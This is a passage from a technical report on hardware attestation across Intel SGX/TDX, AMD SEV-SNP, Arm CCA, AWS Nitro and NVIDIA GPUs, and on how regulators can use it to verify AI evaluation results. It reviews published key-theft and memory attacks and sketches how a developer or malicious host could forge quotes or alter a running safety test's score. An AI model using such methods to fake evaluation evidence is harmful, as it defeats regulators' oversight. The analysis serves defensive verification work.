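4. The host sends the quote to the verifier.

In simplified form,

quote = Sign( attestation key; MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, mode, security versions, enclave's data )

An enclave runs in either production or debug mode. The host can read a debug enclave's memory, so a verifier has to reject its quotes even when everything else matches.

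An enclave's memory is lost when the machine is switched off, so the quoting enclave stores its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret fused into the chip, the enclave's identity and the current security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a serious flaw. SGX protects the attestation key in the same way as any other enclave's data, so an attack that can read enclaves in general can also read the key used to attest them.

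### EPID and DCAP

Intel's first attestation scheme for SGX was Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which was developed from direct anonymous attestation. Each processor has its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from every processor in its group. A valid signature therefore shows that some processor in the group signed, but not which one.

Verifiers forwarded each quote to Intel's online attestation service, which checked the signature for them and returned a signed answer with a status. The status was "trusted" if the machine had the fixes Intel was enforcing, and "group out of date" if it still had a known vulnerability. Other statuses meant that settings had to be changed or protections added to the enclave's own code. Companies needed a commercial licence from Intel to use the service for production software.

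The successor, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) and a chain of certificates. A slide deck by Intel (2024) shows the chain. Intel certifies a provisioning certification key (PCK) for each machine, a second Intel enclave uses the PCK to certify the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the quote:

Intel's root key → PCK → attestation key → quote

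TDX, Intel's newer technology for confidential VMs, reuses this chain. The verifier downloads the certificates, the revocation lists and a signed file called TCB info, which lists the security versions that Intel considers current. It can then check quotes on its own computers.

| | EPID | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Group signature | ECDSA, with a certificate for each machine |
| Who checks a quote | Intel's online service | Anyone with Intel's certificates and TCB info |
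| Can the verifier recognise the machine? | Not in unlinkable mode | Yes |
| What Intel must supply | An answer for every quote | Certificates, revocation lists and TCB info |
| Status | Discontinued on 2 April 2025 | In service |

Intel said it ended EPID because many of the chips using it were past their servicing lifetime, while newer products supported only DCAP. By then, SGX had largely moved from home computers to servers, because Intel had deprecated it on its 11th- and 12th-generation client platforms. Anyone who kept an old EPID quote but not Intel's signed response no longer has a service to check it. A regulator that archives evidence for an evaluation should therefore store everything needed to verify it later.

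The change to DCAP gave up anonymity, which is an advantage for an AI evaluation. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists preventing anonymity where rules forbid it as one use of DCAP.

Verifiers now depend less on Intel. They can work offline, keep their decisions private and continue if Intel's servers fail. But Beekman (2025), writing for Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing software, points out in *Act now* that everyone who checks an Intel quote still relies on the same root key. Intel also decides when a processor's servicing lifetime ends. It then stops assessing the processor for vulnerabilities, and from the next TCB recovery, the newest TCB info no longer allows a positive result. Evidence from an old evaluation could therefore fail a new check even though nobody has found a flaw in the machine that produced it.

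### What one leaked key allows

*SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020), a study of a key theft, describes the attestation key as the only thing that distinguishes a genuine enclave from a malicious simulator. Someone who has the key can write any MRENCLAVE into a quote and sign it on any computer.

Suppose a developer has extracted one key and wants a better score on the safety test. Without running the test code, the developer computes the measurement of the published version, takes the regulator's nonce, hashes the genuine weights and questions with a made-up score of 91, and signs the result. The signature is valid, the certificates lead to Intel's root, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches. The patch-level check also passes if the key came from a machine at the current patch level.

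EPID made such a theft worse because a group contained millions of processors, and in unlinkable mode a verifier couldn't tell whether two quotes came from the same one. An attacker could therefore use one stolen key to sign repeatedly on behalf of the whole group without anyone noticing its reuse. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues add that unlinkable mode was not the recommended default. In linkable mode, a service could at least notice that a quote came from an unfamiliar machine.

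With DCAP, a verifier can accept only listed machines, so a key stolen from some other computer is useless. This doesn't help if the thief owns a listed machine, as a developer running its own evaluation would.

### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Modern processors save time by starting instructions before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to execute them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results. SGX's security depended on this discarded work leaving nothing behind that other software could read.

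Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues disclosed on 14 August 2018, showed that a hostile operating system could read any enclave data held in the processor's fastest cache. It could also bring an enclave's data into that cache without running the enclave, so developers could not prevent the attack by programming their enclaves more carefully. The attack exposed enclave memory, stored register values, sealing keys and the attestation key. It affected SGX processors from 2015 to 2017.

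Intel issued microcode that clears the cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Its attestation service also began to flag machines with Hyper-Threading enabled, because this feature lets an attacker's program share a processor core with the enclave. Since a patch can't make a copied key secret again, Intel also had to move patched machines into new EPID groups with new attestation keys, so that verifiers could stop trusting the old keys.

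Related attacks then read data from small buffers elsewhere in the processor, and Intel responded with microcode that overwrote the buffers. An attack called CacheOut defeated this by moving secrets back into a buffer after the overwriting. In SGAxe, van Schaik and colleagues used CacheOut to attack Intel's quoting enclave, which Intel had recently hardened, on a machine with every published update. They recovered the enclave's sealing key, decrypted the attestation key stored on disk and used it to forge quotes that passed Intel's checks. They could also alter an enclave's sealed files without the enclave detecting the change.

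The attack required switching on a processor feature that operating systems had disabled on newer machines. This is still a fair test, because SGX is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, and such an attacker could switch the feature back on.

The researchers notified Intel in October 2019, and the first results became public on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June. For more than four months, a machine could have every available update, pass attestation and still be open to a published attack, so requiring the latest patches would not have made a verifier any safer.

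Newer hardware did not solve the problem either. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues compared eight processor families from 2015 to 2021. The two newest were immune to Foreshadow and CacheOut but were the only ones vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, a 2022 attack with similar results. Another 2022 flaw, MMIO Stale Data, affected all eight.

Many of the other attacks in the survey infer secrets from an enclave's memory access pattern. Intel leaves enclave developers to defend against most of these attacks. The attacks could expose confidential test questions or model weights, but they threaten the evaluation score itself only if the attacker uses them to recover a signing key.

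### How TCB recovery works

Under EPID, TCB recovery ran as follows:

1. Intel released microcode with a higher security version number.
2. The motherboard vendor put the microcode into a BIOS update, and the machine's owner installed it.
3. At the next start, the processor derived its SGX keys from the new number. Old microcode can't derive keys for a higher number, so returning to the vulnerable version did not expose the new keys.
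4. The machine obtained a new attestation key in a new group.
5. On a date chosen by Intel, the attestation service began to report unpatched machines as out of date.

The operating system can also load microcode, much more conveniently, but under EPID the processor derived its keys before the operating system started. A machine patched by the operating system therefore had the protection but still failed attestation. Recovery depended on motherboard makers, which have to test each BIOS update carefully because a bad one can leave a computer unable to start.

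Van Schaik and colleagues measured the resulting delay for six vulnerabilities that Intel disclosed between 2018 and 2020. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix a given attestation-breaking flaw on a given product. HP took a median of 25 days after disclosure to release a patch, and Lenovo took 125. The median vendor had released patches for half of its product lines after 52 days.

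The true delay was probably longer, because the study assumed that every product it counted as patchable had its patch by the end of the survey, and it left out products that vendors never patched. It also measured when an update appeared on a website, not when owners installed it, which they usually have to do by hand for a BIOS update. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier study in which 78.8% of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of the six SGX flaws within a week, and took 50 to 83 days for the others. Better update software could therefore have removed some of the delay, but only if an operating-system update had been able to change the processor's security version.

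Intel has since added this ability for DCAP machines. The operating system loads the new microcode, closes all enclaves, raises the security version and starts the enclaves again. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, some fixes can now take effect this way, but others still require a new BIOS. Several server processors needed a new BIOS to fix flaws disclosed in August 2025.

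### The emulator and two broken products

To show what stolen keys make possible, van Schaik and colleagues built EGX, an emulator that runs SGX enclaves as ordinary software, without hardware protection, and signs their quotes with extracted keys. They used it to run an Intel sample enclave on Intel and AMD processors and on an Apple M1, which has never supported SGX. In one of its two modes, EGX can load a modified enclave and still report the original MRENCLAVE. In an AI evaluation, this would allow someone to run altered test code and report the measurement of the genuine code.

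The researchers then examined two commercial products. The first was Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $150 million in October 2022. Ordinary blockchains make every transaction public, but Secret Network encrypted its transactions and processed them inside SGX enclaves on computers around the world. The enclaves all derived their decryption keys from one shared 32-byte secret, the consensus seed. A new computer could get the seed by passing attestation.

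Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022, but two months later its attestation service still reported affected machines as trusted. Secret's users believed that the flaw did not affect the network, because its documentation required a server feature that none of the processors in the original ÆPIC study had. The researchers bought a server with a newer Xeon chip, found that it was vulnerable, and used it to join the network. Joining did not require the deposit of about $35,000 that Secret required from computers that propose new blocks. The researchers extracted the server's attestation key and the seed, which could decrypt every private transaction since Secret began offering them in September 2020. For ethical reasons, they decrypted only their own transactions.

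The stolen seed did not let them take anyone's money, because the integrity of Secret's ledger did not depend on SGX. Van Schaik and colleagues report in the published version of their study that Secret blocked new registrations, worked with Intel to identify and exclude the vulnerable types of machine, and later moved to a new seed. But anyone who had obtained the old seed could still read the old transactions.

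The second product was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Its maker, CyberLink, sent disc decryption keys only to an enclave that passed attestation, but it accepted machines with the status "group out of date". The researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched 2015-generation processor. A short Python script replaced the quoting enclave and signed a quote containing the measurement of CyberLink's genuine enclave. CyberLink's server then sent the decryption keys to a program running outside SGX, and the researchers played a disc on a Linux computer without SGX support.

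### The developer's dilemma

CyberLink had a reason to accept outdated machines: its customers wanted to watch films, and many would never update a BIOS. If it had insisted on full patching, it would have lost a large part of its market for weeks after each new flaw, and some of it permanently. But by accepting unpatched machines, it gave up the protection it required SGX for. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma and argue that SGX's update process forced it on anyone with a large user base. They expected CyberLink to keep accepting outdated machines even after they told it about the attack.

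Turning away unpatched machines is easier in an AI evaluation, which uses a limited number of professionally administered servers. A refusal causes a delay and perhaps the cost of a second run. The regulator also has more reason to be strict, because a developer that wants to forge a score can keep a machine unpatched on purpose, whereas a PowerDVD customer with an old BIOS was usually just careless.

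Secret's case is harder to dismiss because a strict policy did not protect it. Its computers checked with Intel, but Intel's assessment was wrong for months. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that services block affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel. This was difficult under EPID because Intel did not publish which groups corresponded to which processors. They also recommend using several encryption keys, so that one stolen key doesn't expose everything, and admitting new machines only by invitation.

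The equivalent for a regulator would be to treat evidence as doubtful if the machine was open to a known attack when it signed. To apply this rule, the regulator would need a reliable signing date. Someone with a stolen key can put any date into a forged quote, so the regulator should rely on its own nonce instead.

### The price of revoking anonymous keys

Van Schaik and colleagues also calculated what would happen if someone stole very large numbers of SGX keys. Revocation took a lot of computation because EPID signatures were anonymous. Each signature included a random base B and a pseudonym K = B^f, where f, as in direct anonymous attestation, was part of the processor's secret. To revoke a machine whose key nobody had published, Intel could put the B and K from one of that machine's signatures on a list. Each time any other machine in the group signed, it then had to produce a separate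 zero-knowledge proof for every entry on the list, showing that its own f did not turn that entry's B into that entry's K.

On a small PC, each entry added about 5 milliseconds to signing and 3 to verification. With 720,000 entries,

720,000 × 5 ms = 3,600 seconds

and a single attestation would take an hour. At $50 for the cheapest suitable processors, an attacker could buy that many for $36 million and expose them all, which would leave Intel to choose between trusting stolen keys and making attestation unusable for the group. Nobody is known to have tried this. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, since the measurements went up to only about 50,000 entries. But the slowdown was linear throughout, and a virus that stole keys from other people's computers would avoid most of the expense.

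If a full private key became public, Intel could use a different list that added only 0.4 milliseconds per entry to verification and no time to signing. DCAP avoids the problem altogether because its certificates already identify the machine and a verifier only has to look them up in a list.

### Intel's case for grace periods

Intel defends giving users a grace period before it enforces updates. It argues that if every unpatched machine failed attestation on the day a flaw became public, a service could lose a large percentage of its users before they had a chance to update. When Intel postponed enforcement of one set of 2022 updates, it cited feedback from partners and functional problems on some products. Enforcement has also been too strict. In May 2025, Intel's service mistakenly required a BIOS update where an update through the operating system should have been enough, as Scott_R_Intel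 acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice on the company's forum.

The SGX.Fail researchers still had reason to press for speed, because Intel's original schedule could evidently have been faster. Intel had planned to enforce the ÆPIC fixes by 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure. After hearing about the attack on Secret, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops.

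With DCAP, Intel leaves the choice to verifiers. It publishes new TCB info soon after disclosure for those who request the "early" version, and releases the same information 12 months later as the "standard" version:

| Recovery | Early | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier that doesn't specify a version gets the standard one, so in December 2026 it will still accept a TDX machine that lacks the fixes disclosed in February. In another forum notice, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel describes the policy as a way to maximise customers' choice and flexibility.

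For a time, a verifier couldn't be sure which version of the TCB info it was getting, because more than one version can be valid at once and the host may supply the file. Beekman explains that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature could not tell an outdated but valid file from the latest one. This mattered little while the versions were at most six weeks apart, but Intel extended the overlap to six months for its March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the one in November 2024. A cloud company could then leave a published flaw unpatched for a year without its customers being able to tell. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and Intel fixed it in April 2025 by starting to publish a signed list of recovery numbers, which verifiers can compare with the number in the file. Fortanix sells a product that makes this check, but the problem it described was real.

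Some services need time to patch, as Intel says, but a 12-month default is harder to justify because it gives the operator a year of convenience while the party relying on the evidence bears the risk. For an AI evaluation, the regulator should require the early version and do its own check of the recovery number, since the developer can install the update before starting the run.

Some flaws require protective changes to the enclave's own code, and Intel states that its data can't show whether an enclave has them. A fully patched machine then gets the status "software hardening needed", and even with current TCB info, the verifier has to check the source code or the build to see whether the program identified by MRENCLAVE includes the changes. A recent patch level also doesn't rule out key theft by someone with physical access to the memory bus, which Intel (2025) considers outside the scope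 of its protections.

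## Attestation chains from AMD, Intel, Arm, AWS and NVIDIA, 2016–2026

An SGX enclave protects part of one program, which is usually too little for an AI evaluation. The operating system, the test code and the graphics driver all handle the model or its answers, so a change to any of them could change the score. A confidential VM protects all three. AMD introduced the first commercial technology of this kind, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Intel, Arm and NVIDIA later built attestation into their own products, and no two of them produce evidence with the same structure.

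### From the chip's secret to the vendor's root

In SEV-SNP, AMD's current design, a small security processor on the same die signs the evidence. It derives its attestation key from secrets fused into the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. As Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, explain, the VM can request a report at any time over an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor passes the request along but can't alter it. The verifier gets the matching certificate from AMD by supplying the chip ID and the firmware versions:

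chip secrets + firmware versions → attestation key → attestation report

AMD root key → AMD signing key → certificate for the attestation key

AMD has a separate root key for each processor generation, so a verifier has to store several.

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. The TDX module, a piece of software signed by Intel, keeps the hypervisor out of it but can't sign evidence that an outsider could check. SGX enclaves on the same processor do that, through the same chain of keys as DCAP. As Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain, an Intel enclave derives the chain's certification key, the PCK, from the processor's secrets and patch level:

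processor secrets + patch level → PCK → attestation key → quote

Intel root key → certificate for the PCK

Arm designs processors but leaves other companies to make most of them, so its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has no single root certificate. Each chip's manufacturer has to certify that chip's platform key. CCA evidence has two parts, which Sardar, Fossati and Frost, in *SoK: Attestation in Confidential Computing*, set out. A protected hardware module signs a statement about the platform's firmware with the platform key. Arm's realm management monitor, which does roughly the job of Intel's TDX module, signs a statement about the VM with a realm key. The platform's statement also covers the public half of the realm key, and this binds the two parts together:

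platform key → platform statement, with the public realm key → realm statement

Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity CCA hardware in 2025, so most of what follows about CCA concerns a specification.

AWS released Nitro Enclaves in 2020. A customer sets aside processor cores and memory from a rented virtual machine for an enclave, which has no disk or network connection. The Nitro hypervisor, which AWS writes and operates, measures the enclave's image and signs an attestation document. A chain of certificates links the document to an AWS root, and the certificate for the signing key is valid for only a few hours. The chip's manufacturer signs nothing in this chain, so an outsider can't trace it to a secret in a particular processor.

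NVIDIA added attestation for confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the H100, announced in 2022. Each GPU leaves the factory with a private identity key, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The GPU signs its evidence with an attestation key certified under that identity. The evidence contains the verifier's nonce and measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The verifier compares the measurements with signed reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version. The evidence doesn't cover the model weights or the programs running on the GPU, and it doesn't identify the confidential VM that the GPU is working for.

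| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA | AWS Nitro Enclaves | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Security processor | SGX quoting enclave | Hardware module for the platform, monitor for the VM | Nitro hypervisor | GPU firmware |
| Measured at launch | VM's initial memory | VM's initial memory, usually its firmware | VM's initial memory | Enclave image, with separate values for kernel and application | GPU firmware and settings |
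| Registers that can change at run time | None | Four | Four | PCRs 16 to 31 | None that the user's software can extend |
| Patch level | Version numbers built into the key | Security versions, checked against Intel's TCB info | Versions and hashes of firmware components | Not reported | Firmware and driver versions, checked against NVIDIA's values |
| What identifies the chip | Chip ID, unless the host hides it | Platform identifier (PPID) | Instance identifier | Nothing; the document names the rented machine | The GPU's own certificate |
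| Who could forge everything | AMD | Intel | The chip's manufacturer | AWS | NVIDIA |

### One measurement or five

SEV-SNP evidence contains one measurement, fixed at launch. TDX has five registers, four of which software can update while the VM runs (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026, *They don't care about this*). According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel's fixed register, MRTD, covers the VM's firmware image. Of the four runtime registers, RTMR 0 covers the firmware's settings, RTMR 1 the kernel and its boot settings, and RTMR 2 the applications, while RTMR 3 is reserved. Software can only extend these registers, as with a TPM's PCRs. CCA has the same arrangement under different names.

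Suppose an auditor publishes reference values for one test image on both AMD and Intel machines, and a developer then replaces the kernel. On a typical AMD machine, the launch measurement covers the kernel, so it changes. On the Intel machine, the launch measurement (MRTD) stays the same and only RTMR 1 changes. A verifier that only compares the launch measurement with its reference value would therefore catch the altered kernel on AMD but miss it on Intel. To catch it on Intel, the verifier also has to check the runtime registers, usually with the help of a log, as with a TPM.

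The runtime registers also keep a cumulative record, which SEV-SNP does not. Test code on TDX can extend a register with the hash of the model weights before it asks the first question. If the developer loads one set of weights, dislikes the early results and loads another, the register will reflect both. On AMD, the test code has to put the hash into the 64 bytes of caller's data, which contain only what the software supplies when it requests a report. The test code can keep its own log to make up for this, but the record then depends on that code being correct.

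Because TDX relies on SGX, the patch level has to cover the SGX enclaves that sign the quotes as well as the TDX module, and a flaw that exposes SGX attestation keys lets an attacker forge TDX quotes. Rezabek and colleagues note that recent physical attacks on SGX keys affected TDX for this reason. Sardar, Fossati and Frost point out that the IETF's attestation architecture, which supplies the standard vocabulary, leaves local attestation out of scope, so it can't describe the exchange between Intel's enclaves. AMD has no such exchange, because its security processor measures the VM, enforces its policy and signs the evidence. That is simpler to verify, but if that one component is misled, it can produce a false report with a valid signature.

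### Evidence wrapped in a virtual TPM

Some cloud providers add a further layer inside the confidential VM, called a paravisor. It has more privileges than the customer's operating system, supplies it with virtual devices and lets the provider move a running VM to another server. Many paravisors also contain a virtual TPM (vTPM), software that imitates a TPM and keeps its own PCRs. A verifier then has a longer route to follow:

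processor's evidence → paravisor → vTPM's key → PCR values → operating system

The processor's evidence describes the paravisor, and the PCRs describe the customer's software. Rezabek and colleagues found that the two sets of measurements can't be matched with each other. The verifier needs separate evidence that the vTPM's key belongs to the paravisor that the processor measured, such as a hash of that key in the caller's data. It also needs a reference value for the paravisor. Until Microsoft introduced an open-source version, OpenHCL, Azure's paravisor was closed source and outsiders couldn't calculate its measurement themselves.

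A vTPM can also run in the hypervisor, outside the confidential VM. A dishonest host can then make it sign any PCR values, so its quote is only as trustworthy as the cloud provider and does not prove hardware protection. A regulator who receives vTPM evidence should therefore ask for the processor's evidence as well.

### When the vendor is also the host

For AMD or Intel evidence from a cloud server, the chip vendor controls the root key and the cloud company runs the machine. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS does both, and it also writes the hypervisor that isolates the enclave. The attestation document can show a regulator that AWS's customer did not alter the enclave, but it can't show that AWS didn't. The verifier also has no patch level to check, so if AWS finds a flaw in its hypervisor, the verifier has to assume that AWS has repaired its servers.

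Nitro attestation may still be useful for an AI evaluation, because a developer who rents an enclave has no physical access to the server and so can't attach a device to the memory or extract a key from the chip. AWS also sets the time in the attestation document, so the regulator gets a signing date that the developer can't choose. The evidence is weakest when AWS has a stake in the result. Amazon develops its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic, and a regulator evaluating either company's models would want evidence that doesn't rest on AWS alone.

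### AMD's first chain and its replacement

AMD's record deserves a closer look because it shows a vendor redesigning its attestation after a failure and then having to repair the new design. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, analysed the original version of SEV, in which each key depended on the next for its authority:

PDH → PEK → CEK → ASK → ARK

The platform Diffie–Hellman key (PDH) set up an encrypted channel to the VM's owner. The firmware generated a platform endorsement key (PEK) and used it to sign the PDH. It then signed the PEK with the chip endorsement key (CEK), which came from the chip's fuses. AMD's signing key (ASK) certified the CEK, and AMD's root key (ARK) certified the ASK. The firmware sent the measurement over the encrypted channel, protected by keys that the owner had chosen. The measurement could convince only the owner, because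 the owner could have written the same message. A regulator could not have used it to check a developer that owned the VM.

Buhren and colleagues used flaws in the firmware to extract the CEK from first-generation EPYC server processors. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the processors still accepted old firmware versions that AMD had signed. An operator could install an old version, extract the key and put the new version back. The key still worked because the CEK depended only on the fuses and did not change with the firmware. The designers of the IBM 4758 had avoided this problem two decades earlier by giving each new version of the software a new key.

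A CEK stolen from one processor also endangered VMs on others. The thief could use it to sign their own PEK, impersonate a genuine AMD server and receive the disk password that a customer meant for a protected VM. When a VM moved between servers, the thief could pose as the destination and receive the VM's memory. The researchers concluded that no software update could fix the existing processors.

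The cloud provider could also issue an optional certificate, signing the PEK to show that it owned the machine. A thief elsewhere couldn't forge that signature, but it gave no protection against a dishonest provider, which was the attacker Buhren and colleagues had in mind. If a neutral company hosts an evaluation, though, the certificate would stop a developer from substituting a key stolen from another machine.

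AMD responded in SEV-SNP with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), an attestation key that the chip calculates from its secrets and the security version numbers of four components: the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Updating any of them produces a new VCEK with its own certificate. A verifier can set a minimum version for each component and so reject a key extracted under older firmware. For compatibility, the host can make the firmware report an older version than it has, but not a newer one.

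In 2021 Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues disturbed the security processor's supply voltage during start-up, which made its permanent start-up code accept firmware that AMD hadn't signed. The equipment cost about $42, and the attack worked on all three generations of EPYC processors then on the market. They extracted the seeds for the VCEK from the newest generation and could then calculate a valid key for every possible combination of versions, so requiring a minimum version can't exclude such keys. To prove the theft, they signed the title of their paper with extracted keys, and anyone can check the signatures against AMD's public keys. An attacker needs physical access to one chip and can then forge reports on any computer. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement about the attack.

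### The microcode flaw

In February 2025, AMD disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how its processors check microcode signatures. The check relied on an insecure hash function, and researchers at Google created microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's own. They demonstrated this on four processor generations, and AMD later added a fifth to the list of affected products. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use such microcode to break the confidentiality and integrity of a VM under SEV-SNP.

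A host could start the approved test image, let the security processor measure it accurately, and then interfere with the VM as it ran. AMD's bulletin describes no stolen attestation key or false measurement. The evidence would be genuine, but a regulator could learn very little from it about the evaluation score.

A BIOS update corrected the signature check. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* explains that the firmware package Ubuntu distributes does not fix the flaw and only lets a machine with the new BIOS show the update in its attestation. Verifiers then had to raise the minimum SNP firmware version they accepted, even though the flaw concerned microcode. For AMD's two oldest EPYC families, which don't support SEV-SNP, the bulletin lists microcode versions but no value that a remote customer could check.

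### Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus

In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published three attacks that needed neither a stolen key nor physical access. All three exploit how the security processor stores a VM's measurement. It calculates the measurement once, at launch, and saves it with the VM's policy in a page of ordinary memory. Each later report takes the measurement from that page. Although the page is encrypted, only a permissions table, also in memory, stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page.

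| Attack | Assumption that failed | Tested on | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The motherboard's firmware has locked the settings that route memory traffic | Zen 5 | Signed reports with a false measurement; debug mode after attestation |
| BreakFAST | The hypervisor can't borrow the security processor's privileges | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Signed reports with a false measurement; debug mode after attestation |
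| Staleus | The security processor and the main cores see the same contents of memory | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Changes to the page that holds the measurement; debug mode after attestation |

AMD treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted but lets it configure some of the routes between the processor, memory and devices. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that the security processor never checked whether the firmware had locked these settings afterwards. A malicious host could leave them unlocked and divert the security processor's writes while it was setting up the permissions table. Start-up appeared to succeed, but the table gave no protection. The researchers then ran an altered image and, in every attempt, obtained a signed report containing the genuine image's measurement.

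Fabricked also switches on debug mode, which on AMD lets the host read and write a VM's memory. A verifier would reject a VM that started in this mode, so the attack enables it after attestation. Enabling it took 1.6 milliseconds on average over about a thousand trials. In an AI evaluation, the host could do this once the test was running, raise the count of correct answers and let the genuine test code hash the false total. A second report at the end would reveal the change only if the host had not first restored the original page, which the same access lets it do. AMD's severity score for Fabricked counts a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that reads the VM's memory.

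Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used the same routing weakness in *BreakFAST* to make the security processor change settings that only it may change. This removed the checks that keep devices away from a VM's memory, so a device under the host's control could alter the protected page. They blame both the routing and the security processor's routine use of its full privileges for memory operations that don't require them.

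In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor can use a setting to make the security processor ignore newer data in the main cores' caches. The security processor can then act on outdated memory contents, or have its own changes overwritten later. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the page that holds the measurement and policy, which gave them full access to the memory of a VM that had already passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes the same problem as a potential loss of the guest's integrity.

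None of the three attacks depends on extracting the VCEK, which makes recovery easier than it was for SGX. A false report from an unpatched machine carries the unpatched version number, so a verifier can reject it by raising the minimum version it accepts. However, AMD (2026) says that one of the two BreakFAST flaws could allow an attacker to run arbitrary code on the security processor. Such code might well be able to reach the signing keys, although the published attack doesn't do this.

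### Showing that a machine is patched

For Fabricked, the VCEK did what AMD had designed it to do. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum SNP firmware version that indicates the fix, as it had done for the microcode flaw:

| Processor family | Minimum for the microcode flaw | Minimum for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 24 | 29, and mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 9004 | 23 | 28 |
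| EPYC 9005 | No value listed | 5 |

The numbers mean different things on different processors, so even a verifier that handles only AMD machines needs a separate rule for each family. A single minimum of 24 would accept an EPYC 7003 that was still vulnerable to Fabricked and reject a patched EPYC 9005.

It is harder to check whether a machine has the BreakFAST fix. AMD's bulletin once gave values for BreakFAST too, but the company removed them on 24 September 2026 without giving a reason. The BreakFAST fixes for the main server processors arrived in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fixes, so the Fabricked minimum is a reasonable substitute, although AMD no longer gives verifiers a value that specifically shows the BreakFAST fix is present.

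AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor. AMD treats physical attacks as outside SEV-SNP's protection, and its 2025 bulletin on memory-bus interposition offers no mitigation, but it repaired this flaw as an extra precaution. A single bit in the attestation evidence's description of the platform indicates the repair. On EPYC 7003 processors, AMD did not raise the boot loader's version number.

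A bit in the report is weaker evidence than a version number built into the key. Old firmware can't produce the VCEK for a newer version, but compromised firmware can set any bit before signing the report. Trail of Bits found the same weakness in WhatsApp's patch-level check. A verifier should still require the bit, because an unpatched machine won't set it unless its firmware has been compromised. But the verifier can't rely on the bit to expose a developer that has already exploited the flaw.

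The timing of disclosure also favoured the host. The ETH researchers told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, AMD released fixes to manufacturers from late November, and the public learned of the flaw on 14 April 2026. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to hear about such a flaw before their customers to install the fix, even though confidential computing is supposed to guard against those providers. A regulator that accepted a score in January 2026 could not have known which minimum to demand, and would have to check the archived evidence again in April.

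These failures don't show that AMD's design is worse than Intel's. Schlüter and colleagues first considered Intel's protection against a malicious motherboard, but gave up because the checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes much of the code they needed. They mention a Google review that found no weakness of this kind in TDX, although the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX or CCA, which have no equivalent of AMD's security processor, and public documents suggest that CCA machines will accept only signed code throughout start-up. It is still unknown whether something like BreakFAST is possible on TDX or CCA.

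### What formal models establish

A formal model describes a system in mathematics or logic so that a tool can examine every behaviour the model allows. For CCA, Sardar, Fossati and Frost used ProVerif, which looks for attacks on a protocol while treating its cryptography as unbreakable. The property they specified was, in simplified form,

verifier accepts data ⇒ attester sent that data

They applied it to both the platform's statement and the VM's. The model assumes that the verifier already has the right public key for the platform, and that the realm key reaches the monitor over a secure channel inside the chip. Because of the first assumption, the analysis leaves out the certificate chain, including any mistake the manufacturer makes in deciding which keys to certify. The second assumes the security of the kind of internal connection that the ETH researchers attacked on AMD processors.

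*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) cites an earlier ProVerif specification of TDX's attestation protocol and a separate verification of a trust domain's life cycle. It contrasts these with Google's review of TDX, which found 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 flaws but gave no formal guarantee. Rezabek and colleagues proved a stronger property for their own protocol, which combines a TDX quote with TPM evidence from the data centre. In their model, an attacker who controls the host's software can't distinguish the protocol from an ideal service that truthfully reports what is running and where. The proof assumes that the data centre's operator physically protects the machines and issues honest certificates for their TPMs. A developer that runs its own data centre can't satisfy that assumption by itself.

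Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, modelled SEV with features from SEV-SNP and verified properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their definition of integrity compares two runs of the same VM:

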